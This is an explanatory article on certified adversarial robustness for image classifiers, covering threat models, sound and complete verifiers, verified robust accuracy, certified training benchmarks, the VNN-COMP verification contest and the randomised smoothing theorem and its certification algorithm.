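# Measuring certified adversarial robustness: verified accuracy, rejection rates and probabilistic guarantees

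## What a robustness certificate claims

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. It predicts the class with the highest score. It can be very accurate on ordinary pictures and still fail on pictures that an adversary has altered too slightly for a person to notice. Certified robustness, a branch of machine learning, addresses this weakness with proofs. A certified defence proves, for a given input, that no alteration within a stated size can change the prediction.

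Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these altered images "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used optimisation to search for the smallest change r to an image x that would make the network assign x + r to a different, chosen class. For every network and every sample they tried, they found an altered image that the eye could hardly tell from the original. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, yet a classifier still got 51% of them right. Crafted changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Passing a random-noise test is therefore very weak evidence of safety against an adversary.

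Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect with simple arithmetic. Suppose a unit multiplies n inputs by weights of average magnitude m and adds the results. An adversary who shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn, because all the shifts push the sum the same way, whereas random shifts would mostly cancel out. The change in the sum grows with n while the shift per pixel stays at ε, and a colour photograph can easily have a hundred thousand inputs.

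### Threat models and norms

A robustness guarantee means little unless it specifies the set of changes it covers, called the threat model. In most of the literature, the threat model allows every input x′ within a distance ε of the original x, measured by one of three norms, which are ways of measuring the length of a list of numbers. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. For a two-pixel image, the permitted region is a square under ℓ∞, a circle under ℓ2 and a diamond under ℓ1, as the survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) illustrates.

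A digital image commonly stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest possible change is one step, or 1/255 of the range. Goodfellow and his co-authors changed the prediction of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, with an ε of 0.007, which is one step on that network's input scale. Benchmarks often use an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, which allows every value to change by up to eight steps in either direction. An ℓ2 radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

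Two scores "at ε = 0.5" can't be compared without knowing which norm each one uses. An image from CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small colour pictures in ten classes, consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. If an adversary shifts all of them by 8/255, the change has an ℓ2 length of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius 1.0 does not cover it. An ℓ2 certificate of radius r on d inputs guarantees ℓ∞ robustness only up to r/√d. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 therefore guarantees ℓ∞ robustness only up to roughly 0.66/255, which is less than the smallest step the file can store.

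The limit ε also cannot be arbitrarily large, because the set-up assumes that a permitted change leaves the true class unchanged. Li and colleagues point out that on MNIST, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5 lets an adversary turn any digit into the same uniform half-grey image, so it no longer makes sense to require robustness.

Some threat models are not norm balls. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks for an annual contest among verification programs. One covers the images that result when a camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre. Another uses a box around the numerical encodings of reworded versions of a sentence. A proof applies to every point in that box but gives no guarantee for a rewording whose encoding falls outside it.

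### Local robustness, and why attacks cannot prove it

Write F(x) for the class that the model predicts at x. The model is locally robust at x when

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

In words: every input within ε of x gets the same prediction as x. To check this, researchers work with the scores behind the prediction. Let c = F(x) and let f_j(x′) be the score of class j at x′. The margin at x′ is the lead of class c over its closest rival,

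m(x′) = f_c(x′) − max f_j(x′), with the maximum taken over all j ≠ c.

The model is locally robust at x if the smallest margin in the permitted region is positive. The property is called local because it concerns one input. It cannot hold at every input, because a classifier that predicts more than one class must have a boundary between classes, and inputs closer than ε to that boundary cannot be robust.

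An attack searches for an x′ with a negative margin. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the network's error and moves back into the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. Finding one such x′ refutes local robustness, but a failed search establishes very little, because an attack examines only a tiny fraction of the permitted images. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, which gives as many as 17^3072 permitted images, a number with about 3,780 digits.

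A network can withstand known attacks and still not be robust. Cohen and colleagues recall that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked robust under the attacks of their day. SoundnessBench, a benchmark in the 2026 contest, includes networks with planted counterexamples designed to be hard for PGD to find. If an attack finds no counterexample in one of these networks, it would be wrong to conclude that the network is robust.

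A certificate is a proof, or in some methods a statistical bound at a stated confidence, that the margin stays positive over the entire region. It holds against attacks not yet invented, however much the adversary knows about the network. A model's true robustness lies between the lower estimate from certificates and the higher estimate from attacks.

### Sound, complete and incomplete verifiers

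A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a model is locally robust at an input. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes three possible outputs: proved robust, counterexample found, and inconclusive. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a non-robust input, and complete if it certifies every robust input given enough time.

Neither soundness nor completeness is worth much alone, since a program that always returns "inconclusive" is sound and one that certifies everything is complete. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that an attack becomes a complete verifier if its failure is treated as a certificate, because a truly robust input has no adversarial example to find, but this verifier is not sound. A guarantee requires soundness. A sound but incomplete verifier errs only by failing to certify some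 robust inputs, so a missing certificate may mean that the input is vulnerable or that the method is too weak.

Complete verification can also take a long time. Exact verification is NP-complete even for simple properties, and the time known algorithms need can grow exponentially with network size. Contest organisers and researchers therefore set a time limit, which makes a complete verifier behave like an incomplete one. Ladner and colleagues report a run of α,β-CROWN, the winning program of 2026, on six networks trained for certification. The program had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 verification tasks and left 2,994 undecided. On the worst of the six networks, it left 14.33% undecided.

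A verification algorithm that is sound on paper can still give wrong results in practice, because programs have bugs. In the 2026 contest, the organisers counted at least one incorrect result for eight of the thirteen programs, though their count also includes counterexamples that a program failed to supply. The winner had one, fourth-placed NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate, an early prototype, had 955. Szász and colleagues show that even a correct proof about the network as a mathematical function may not hold when a computer runs the network with rounded arithmetic.

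### Three families of certifier

Exact solvers exploit the structure of the network. Its most common unit, the ReLU, leaves a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so it has two states and is linear in each. Early methods handed the resulting either-or constraints to general-purpose solvers. Current ones use branch and bound. The program first quickly computes a lower bound on the margin and stops if the bound is positive. Otherwise it picks a unit that could be in either state, splits the problem into two cases, and bounds each again. With k undecided units there may be 2^k cases, so the running time can grow exponentially. The best programs in the 2026 contest combine this splitting with fast bounds computed on graphics processors.

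Bound propagation avoids the splitting. Its simplest version, interval bound propagation, records the lowest and highest value each unit could take over the whole permitted region and computes the same pair for the next layer, until it can compare the lowest score of the predicted class with the highest score of each rival. This takes about as much computation as running the network normally, but the bounds are loose. If two units both equal the same number between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always zero, yet interval arithmetic allows anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Methods that carry linear formulas through the layers keep track of some of these relationships between units, but in the survey by Li and colleagues even the tightest method that approximates each ReLU separately usually certified a radius 1.5 to 5 times smaller than exact verification did. Lipschitz bounds are a related approach.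 If the margin can change by at most L per unit of distance, a margin of m at x certifies every radius below m/L, so a margin of 2 with L = 4 certifies every radius below 0.5. For an ordinary network the provable L is usually too large to be useful, so designers train the network to keep it small or build it from layers whose L is 1.

Randomised smoothing changes the classifier instead of analysing it. The new classifier adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs a base model of any design on each, and returns the most common class. A small change to the input barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so a class with a large lead keeps it, and a theorem converts the lead into a radius within which the prediction provably stays the same. The certificate covers only this smoothed classifier, not the base model. The vote shares of a neural network cannot be computed exactly, so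 the certifier estimates them by sampling and accepts a small failure probability α, often 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues used the method in 2019 to certify 49% of test images on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against ℓ2 changes below 0.5, when no other certified defence had proved feasible at that scale.

Training matters as much as the choice of certifier. Li and colleagues found that a model trained for one family of certifiers often scores poorly under a certifier from another, so a low score may reflect a poor match between model and certifier. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) also report in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that networks trained with interval bound propagation (IBP) generally do far worse on unaltered data than conventionally trained ones.

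### Offline and run-time use

Before deployment, an evaluator can estimate how robust a model will be by running a verifier on a labelled test set. The usual measure is verified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. On CIFAR-10, one of the contest networks had a plain accuracy of 57.19% and a verified robust accuracy of 35.49% at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Verified robust accuracy is an average over the test set, and it carries over to deployment only if the inputs there resemble the test inputs.

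An adversary can deliberately break that condition. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, planted a hidden trigger in a model by poisoning 1% of its training data. Adding the trigger to inputs cut certified robustness by up to 95 percentage points. Ordinary test images do not contain the trigger, so the offline evaluation did not detect this drop.

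The alternative is to run the certifier on each input as it arrives. If it produces a certificate, the system accepts the prediction. Otherwise, the system abstains, meaning that it returns no class, and hands the case to a fallback such as a human operator. This approach does not need a representative test set, but the fallback may be slow or expensive, and the backdoor of Lorenz and colleagues works by forcing the system to use the fallback.

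A run-time certificate establishes that tampering of the permitted size could not have changed the prediction. Suppose the system receives x and certifies it at ε. If x is a tampered version of some original within ε of it, that original lies inside the certified region and gets the same prediction. Lorenz and colleagues describe the guarantee this way in their abstract, but elsewhere they write that the certificate guarantees that nobody manipulated the input. That does not follow, because an adversary may well have altered the input without changing the prediction.

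The same reasoning shows that a certificate never establishes that a prediction is correct. Consider a classifier that returns "cat" for every picture. It is locally robust everywhere, at any ε and in any norm, so a verifier could certify all of its predictions. Yet it would be right only 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes. Offline, these errors can be found by comparing predictions with the labels, but at run time there are no labels, and a stable mistake passes the check just as a stable correct answer does. Published definitions differ on whether the prediction must be correct. Li et al. and Kaulen et al. require every permitted input to receive the true label, while Lorenz et al. compare the prediction only with the model's own output at x. A certified share under the second definition can include confident, provably stable errors, so it helps to check which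 definition each figure uses before comparing them.

An evaluator therefore needs to know how much of the test set a certified defence both classifies correctly and certifies, and for which threat model; how many inputs it rejects, including ones it classified correctly; and with what certainty each guarantee holds.

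## Computing verified robust accuracy

Verified robust accuracy (VRA) counts the test inputs that pass two checks at once. Take n test inputs x₁, …, xₙ with true labels y₁, …, yₙ, a model F, a perturbation limit ε and a verifier V. Then

VRA = (number of inputs xᵢ with F(xᵢ) = yᵢ at which V proves F locally robust for ε) / n.

The verifier is part of the definition, so a VRA is always the score of a model and a verifier together.

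### Running the evaluation

The evaluator first fixes everything that affects the score: the trained model, the norm, ε, the test inputs, the verifier and its settings, and the time limit per input. It is best to fix these before seeing any results, because choosing a convenient subset of inputs or a longer time limit afterward can raise the score. Every input then goes through the same steps.

1. Run the model on the unaltered input. A wrong prediction counts against the score, and the input needs no further work.
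2. Attack the input, for example with PGD. If the attack finds a permitted change that alters the prediction, record the input as broken.
3. Run the verifier on the remaining inputs. Record an input as certified if the verifier finds a proof, as broken if it finds a counterexample, and as undecided if it runs out of time or ends without an answer.

Attacking first saves time and leaves the VRA unchanged, since a sound verifier could never have certified a broken input.

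Suppose the test set has 1,000 inputs and the model classifies 900 of them correctly. Of those 900, the verifier certifies 600, the attack breaks 150, and 150 stay undecided. The VRA is 600/1,000, or 60%. The attack accuracy also counts the undecided inputs, because the attack failed on them, so it is 750/1,000, or 75%. True robust accuracy on this test set is between 60%, if every undecided input is vulnerable, and 75%, if every one is robust. If an evaluator publishes only the 60%, readers can't tell that the model might be considerably better.

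Undecided inputs also use most of the computing time. In the α,β-CROWN run mentioned earlier, the 2,994 undecided tasks would have taken about 35 days of computation if each had used its full 1,000-second limit. Evaluators therefore often test only a subset, which adds sampling error. For a share p measured on n randomly chosen inputs, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At a VRA of 60%, this is about ±10 points with 100 inputs, ±3 points with 1,000, and ±1 point with the 10,000 images of the full CIFAR-10 test set.

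The margin is separate from the 15-point gap between VRA and attack accuracy. It shrinks with more test inputs, whereas the gap can shrink with a longer time limit or a stronger attack. Allowing for both, the example model's true robust accuracy on new inputs could be anywhere from about 57% to 78%.

Comparing two models on the same inputs is more precise than these margins suggest, because certified models tend to fail on the same pictures. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained networks on MNIST with six methods and verified them at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. The verifier certified all six networks on 9,180 of the 10,000 test digits and none of them on 452. If the failures had been independent, the expected counts would have been 6,816 and 0. Any two of these networks can differ only on the remaining 368 digits, which limits the margin on the difference between their VRAs to about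 ±0.4 points, compared with about ±0.7 for separate test sets.

### How the verifier can change the ranking

In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) show with a single MNIST network how much a weak verifier can lower a VRA. They used two incomplete verifiers, a fast one based on linear programming and a slower, tighter one based on semidefinite programming. At most 48% of the inputs could have been robust. The slower verifier alone certified 22% in 156 minutes. When they ran the fast verifier first and sent only the inputs it failed to certify to the slower one, they certified 36% in 72 minutes.

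Combining the two verifiers raised the network's score by 14 points to 36%, although the network itself had not changed. In principle the tighter verifier should have reached 36% by itself, but in practice it often failed to converge. Combining verifiers is legitimate because one sound proof is enough to certify an input. However, the 36% can't fairly be compared with the score of another network tested with only one of the two verifiers.

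Maleki and Adibi also discuss the mismatch described earlier, in which a network trained for one kind of certifier scores poorly under another. The MNIST network was an example, because its designers had trained it with a semidefinite method and neither verifier used the same formulation. Running several verifiers reduces this problem but does not remove it. Even the combined method left a gap of 12 points between the certified share and the 48% ceiling.

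Changing the time limit can have the same effect. The model from the worked example has 600 inputs certified and 150 undecided, while a second model has 570 certified and 250 undecided. The first model leads by 60% to 57%. If a longer limit allows the verifier to certify half of each model's undecided inputs, the second model leads by 69.5% to 67.5%.

No general correction factor can turn a fast verifier's score into the true one. Li and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier is guaranteed to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete verifier would. The practical solution is to run every model in a comparison through the same verifier with the same time limit. Mao and colleagues complain that researchers often skip this because of the computation required and instead copy figures for competing methods from earlier papers, even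 where the verifier and time limit were different.

### Choosing the denominator

VRA divides by all the test inputs, including those the model gets wrong. Other published shares look similar but measure different things. In the worked example, the verifier certified 600 of the 900 correctly classified inputs, or 66.7%. This figure is the share of correct predictions that have a proof, and it doesn't account for lost accuracy. A model that is right on only 100 of 1,000 inputs and certified on 95 of those would score 95% on this measure, with a VRA of 9.5%.

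Some authors do not require the prediction to be correct. Suppose the verifier also examines the 100 misclassified inputs and proves that 40 of the wrong predictions are stable. The certified share is then 640/1,000, or 64%. A paper's formula doesn't always show which definition applies. Maleki and Adibi, for instance, define y as the class the network assigns to the input and a few lines later call it the true class.

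Dividing by decided inputs alone is worse. In the example it gives 600/750, or 80%, and an evaluator could raise the score by setting a time limit so short that only the easy proofs finish. The denominator should therefore include undecided inputs.

### Networks trained for the score

A designer can build VRA into training. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) does this with the GloRo Net, which adds one output, ⊥, to an ordinary classifier. This output means "no certificate", and the network abstains whenever ⊥ has the highest score.

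The score of ⊥ comes from a Lipschitz bound. Let Kᵢ be an upper bound on how much the score of class i can change per unit of distance in the input. If the network predicts class j with score yⱼ, then within a distance ε this score can fall by at most Kⱼε, and the score yᵢ of a rival class can rise by at most Kᵢε. The network therefore computes

y⊥ = max [yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε], with the maximum taken over all i ≠ j.

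If yⱼ exceeds y⊥, no other class can outscore class j anywhere in the permitted region, so the prediction is certified. For example, suppose the leading score is 5, the best rival's score is 3, and both bounds equal 4. At ε = 0.14, y⊥ is 3 + (4 + 4) × 0.14 = 4.12, which is below 5, so the network returns class j. At ε = 0.3, y⊥ rises to 5.4 and the network abstains.

⊥ is never the correct label during training, so the extended network is right on an input only when its prediction is both correct and certified. The VRA of the original network under this verifier is the extended network's accuracy with every ⊥ counted as an error. Ordinary training methods can therefore improve the VRA directly, although Leino and colleagues got better results with a loss that weighs correctness and robustness separately.

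The difficulty is keeping the bounds small. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of this line of work, explains that feed-forward networks made of standard layers other than attention all have a Lipschitz constant, but ordinary training leaves its value unknown. Leino and colleagues bound it by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input. On CIFAR-10, this product was over ten million for a conventionally trained network and 15.8 for a GloRo Net. They compute the product once, after training, and certifying an input then takes no more computation than running the network.

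Their CIFAR-10 comparison used an ℓ2 limit of 36/255, or about 0.14. KW and BCP are earlier certified-training methods.

| Method | Accuracy | Attack accuracy (PGD) | VRA | Time to certify the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.7% | 31.9% | 0.0% | not given |
| KW | 60.1% | 56.2% | 50.9% | 2,515.6 s |
| BCP | 65.7% | 60.8% | 51.3% | 5.8 s |
| GloRo | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% | 0.4 s |
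| Randomised smoothing | 74.1% | not given | 64.2% | 36,845.5 s |

Smoothing has the highest VRA, but its certificates are statistical and took more than ten hours to compute. GloRo leads the deterministic methods by 7.1 points. It also has the widest gap between VRA and attack accuracy of the three certified-training methods, at 10.8 points compared with 5.3 for KW. Its quick Lipschitz check probably fails to certify a larger share of the robust inputs than the other methods' checks do. If so, its true lead is larger than the VRA column shows. On MNIST at an ℓ2 limit of 1.58, GloRo reached a VRA of 62.8%, compared with 47.9% for BCP and 59.1% for smoothing.

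Leino and colleagues took the VRAs of KW and BCP from the original papers where they could. Each method uses its own verifier, so the table ranks combinations of training and verification and does not isolate the effect of training.

Later Lipschitz networks score higher. *LipNeXt* (2026) lists SLL X-Large, a network with 236 million parameters, at 73.3% accuracy and 64.8% VRA for the same ℓ2 limit of 36/255. Its VRA falls to 47.1% at 108/255. The paper's own LipNeXt networks do better at nearly every radius. Making them larger still kept raising accuracy on unaltered images but lowered VRA, which the paper attributes to overfitting on a small data set. An evaluator therefore can't use one score as a proxy for the other.

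### Current results for certified training

For ℓ∞ limits, CTBench by Mao and colleagues is the most careful comparison because it removes several differences that distort quoted scores. They retrained the leading methods on one network architecture, tuned each systematically, and verified every network with MN-BaB, a program that combines fast bounds with branch and bound. They searched for counterexamples with PGD and MN-BaB's own search on the certifiably trained networks, and with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, on the others.

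The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results. PGD training fits the network to attacked images. IBP training minimises the worst loss that interval bounds allow over the whole permitted region. SABR applies those bounds only to a small box around an attacked image, and MTL-IBP minimises a weighted mixture of the PGD and IBP losses.

| Training | ε | Accuracy | VRA | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
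| PGD | 2/255 | 88.67% | ≈ 0 | 72.41% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 67.49% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 77.86% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 78.71% | ≈ 0 | 35.93% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.51% | 35.28% | 35.48% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 52.71% | 35.34% | 36.11% |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 54.28% | 35.41% | 36.02% |

At 2/255, the PGD-trained network has the highest attack accuracy and the lowest VRA, so its true robust accuracy could lie almost anywhere below 72.41%. The "≈ 0" VRA is a rough figure because Mao and colleagues tried only the first ten images, gave the verifier 1,000 seconds for each, and certified none. That result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a certifiable share of up to about 26%. Li and colleagues note that complete verifiers have found high robustness in small PGD-trained networks, whereas most incomplete ones have not, so a VRA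 near zero may reflect the verifier's limits more than the network's lack of robustness.

For the IBP network at 2/255, VRA and attack accuracy differ by only 0.11 points, so its robust accuracy on the test set is known to within 0.11 points. The MTL-IBP network's VRA exceeds the IBP network's attack accuracy by more than 8 points, so the MTL-IBP network is more robust regardless of how the undecided inputs would be resolved.

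Dividing by only the correctly classified inputs would reverse the ranking. The verifier certified 83.0% of the IBP network's correct predictions and 81.7% of the MTL-IBP network's. At 8/255 the figures are 72.7% and 65.2%, so IBP again ranks higher, even though MTL-IBP has higher accuracy and slightly higher VRA.

Progress at the larger limit has been slow. MTL-IBP's VRA there is 0.13 points higher than plain IBP's. That is 13 images in 10,000, too few to establish a difference, though its gain of nearly 6 points in ordinary accuracy is real. The 2026 contest network mentioned earlier, with a VRA of 35.49%, is only 0.08 points above MTL-IBP, and its evaluators used a different verifier. Mao and colleagues found that much of the apparent progress elsewhere also disappeared when they tuned old methods carefully. On MNIST at 0.3, IBP's certified error in published figures was 8.15% higher,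 in relative terms, than that of the best recent method. After they tuned all the methods equally, the difference was 2.48%.

### What the verification contest measures

The annual contest VNN-COMP compares verifiers on fixed networks, whereas a certified-training benchmark compares networks using a fixed verifier. Each contest instance consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. The property is often local robustness at one image, but some benchmarks concern aircraft controllers, power grids or database systems.

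Under the 2026 rules, which Ladner and colleagues describe, a program earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and loses 150 points for an incorrect result. VRA has no such penalty, so a faulty verifier that certifies vulnerable inputs will raise the VRA score. The organisers rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best program gets 100, then add the scores across benchmarks. They give no bonus for finishing before the time limit, and every team chooses from a list of rented machines of equal cost.

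The contest organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so when two programs disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce the counterexample. In 2026 they began requiring the altered input to satisfy the stated limits exactly. Earlier contests allowed a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same instance could both count as correct.

α,β-CROWN came first among the thirteen programs in 2026, followed by Vibecheck from Stony Brook University and the French program PyRAT. It also won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. These placings are a reasonable guide to choosing a verifier, though a program that does well across many applications isn't necessarily the best for a given image classifier.

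Contest results should not be read as VRAs, for two reasons. First, the rules limit the total time for a benchmark to six hours, which allows 3.6 minutes per image for 100 images but only about two seconds per image for the full CIFAR-10 test set. Second, proposers filter their images. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reproduce the description of a benchmark with two vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. Its designers started with the CIFAR-10 test set at an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255. They removed the images that a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts could break and those that a simple bound could already certify, then drew 100 of the remaining images for each network. If a program solves half of these instances, that result covers only difficult images. The networks' VRA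 could be much higher or lower, depending on how many images the designers removed at each step.

### Whether Bayes error sets a ceiling

The slow progress may mean that CIFAR-10 scores are approaching a limit that no training method can pass. Zhang and Sun (2024) argue this in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier, and it is above zero when the same picture could belong to more than one class. If p(k | x) is the probability that picture x belongs to class k, the Bayes error is the average over all pictures of 1 − max p(k | x), where the maximum is over the classes. Suppose one picture in ten is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and the rest are unambiguous. Even the best classifier gets half of the ambiguous pictures wrong, so the Bayes error is 5%.

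Zhang and Sun argue that robustness makes this overlap worse. A robust classifier has to give one answer throughout the region around each input. They treat this as classifying a blurred version of the data, in which each picture's probability is spread evenly over its region. Blurring makes neighbouring classes overlap more, which increases the unavoidable error. From their estimate of the overlap in CIFAR-10, they derive an upper bound of 67.49% on the certified robust accuracy of any classifier, and compare it with the 62.84% that the best published method had reached by 2023. The 62.84% figure matches the one Mao and colleagues list for SABR's original publication at an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255, so the bound evidently refers to the same limit.

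The later VRA of 64.41% from CTBench is still below the 67.49% bound. The attack results are harder to reconcile with it. A limit that comes from the data applies to true robust accuracy, whether or not a verifier can prove it, and the PGD-trained network withstood AutoAttack on 72.41% of the test images. If the bound is right, the attack must have missed counterexamples on roughly 490 of the 10,000 images. This is possible because attack accuracy is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A complete verifier with enough time could settle the question, but until someone runs one, the attack result neither refutes nor supports the bound.

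The size of the claimed effect is a better reason for doubt. A conventionally trained network of the CTBench architecture classifies 91.27% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the Bayes error without perturbations can hardly be more than about 9%. A ceiling of 67.49% means an unavoidable error of at least 32.5%. To account for the difference, changes of at most two steps per pixel value would have to make more than a fifth of the images impossible to classify robustly. But the threat model assumes that such changes don't alter the true class. If that holds for every test image, a classifier that always returned the true class would be correct and robust on all of them. Leino and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for finite sets of inputs. If inputs from different classes are more than 2ε apart, some classifier exists that a global Lipschitz bound can certify on every one. Their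 result does not show that training can find such a classifier.

The disagreement is about how much the classes overlap within 2/255, which is hard to measure. Zhang and Sun acknowledge that nobody knows the true distribution of the data, so any figure for the Bayes error of real images must rely on an approximation. CIFAR-10 has only one label for each image of 3,072 numbers, which is little evidence for the probability of every class at every point. Zhang and Sun are right that the best achievable robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows, and their estimated bound fell with ε on every data set they tried. But 67.49% is an estimate with an unknown error, and an evaluator shouldn't rely on it to treat a VRA of 64% as nearly perfect.

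## Certifying one input by randomised smoothing

The verifiers described so far answer yes or no for a chosen ε. Randomised smoothing instead gives each input its own certified radius.

### The theorem

Let f be the base classifier and g the smoothed one. For an input x, g(x) is the class that f is most likely to return when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added independently to each pixel value of x.

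The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.5, the noise added to a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has an ℓ2 length of about 194, whereas the certified radii are around 1. Designers therefore usually train f on noisy images. Training it only on clean images sharply lowers certified accuracy, according to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026).

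Suppose that, under this noise, f returns class A with probability at least p_A and returns each other class with probability at most p_B, where p_A ≥ p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g then returns A for every x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Here δ is the adversary's change to the image, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability back into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1, and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

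The formula becomes simpler if the certifier estimates only p_A. The other classes together have at most the remaining probability, so p_B can be set to 1 − p_A. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the radius becomes

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

This is the two-class radius, because it treats all the rivals as one class. It is positive only if p_A is above one half.

### Why the worst case is a half-space

The theorem makes no assumptions about f beyond its class probabilities at x. To prove it, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst base classifier consistent with those probabilities. In the two-class case, this is the classifier that returns A least often under noise centred on x + δ, among all those that return A with probability p_A under noise centred on x.

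The worst classifier returns A at points that are likely under the original noise but unlikely under the shifted noise. These are the points z where the density of the shifted noise divided by the density of the original noise is smallest. For two Gaussians with the same σ, this ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, and it grows with that distance. The worst classifier therefore returns A on a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The half-space lies on the side opposite to the shift and extends forward until its probability under the original noise is p_A. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about hypothesis tests, guarantees that no other region with probability p_A under the original noise is less likely under the shifted noise.

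This boundary is at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Shifting the image by δ moves the centre of the noise ‖δ‖ closer to it, so the probability of A falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

Class A's worst-case probability after a shift δ is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, this limit is 1.163. A shift of 1.0 leaves A with a probability of at least about 63%, and a shift of 1.163 can reduce it to 50%. The same argument works with a runner-up class. In the worst case, the runner-up's region is a half-space on the opposite side from A's, and its probability can rise to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). R is the distance at which the two worst-case probabilities are equal.

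Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius follows from the class probabilities alone, because the half-space classifier fits those probabilities and changes its answer just beyond R. A real network may still be robust well beyond its certified radius. In their one-dimensional example, σ = 1 and the base classifier returns class −1 on a short interval around zero and class 1 everywhere else. If the interval runs from −0.613 to 0.613, the noisy input lands outside it 54% of the time at x = 0 and more often at any other x. The smoothed classifier therefore returns 1 everywhere, yet the theorem certifies a radius of only 0.1 at x = 0.

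### The certification algorithm

The algorithm CERTIFY estimates a lower bound on p_A by sampling.

1. Make n₀ noisy copies of x, run f on each, and take the most common class as the guess for A.
2. Make n fresh noisy copies, run f on each, and count the number k that receive class A.
3. Compute a lower bound on p_A from k, n and the failure probability α.
4. If the bound is above one half, return class A with radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

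Cohen and colleagues used n₀ = 100, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001. Certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on their hardware. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify all 50,000 ImageNet validation images at over 1,500 GPU-hours.

Step 3 uses the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. If f returns A with probability p, the count k follows a binomial distribution with n trials. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound is the value of p at which the chance of getting k or more votes is exactly α. For any smaller p, such a high count would be even less likely. The bound exceeds the true p_A in at most a fraction α of repeated runs, whatever the true value is. It equals the α quantile of a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution. Cohen and colleagues compute it with a function from the Python library statsmodels that returns two-sided intervals, so they pass it 2α. Passing α instead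 keeps the certificate valid but makes the radius slightly smaller than necessary.

CERTIFY uses separate samples to guess the top class and to estimate its probability. A class that wins a vote probably won partly by chance, so an estimate from the same votes would tend to be too high; a later section covers errors of this kind. A wrong guess in step 1 does not make the certificate unsound, because a class that is not the true winner has a probability of at most one half. The bound in step 3 then exceeds one half with probability at most α, and otherwise CERTIFY abstains. Wrong guesses are also rare where they would matter. If two classes have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a vote of 100 samples picks the wrong one about 2% of the time, and the true two-class radius at σ = 0.5 is only 0.13. At 90% to 10%, a wrong guess practically never happens.

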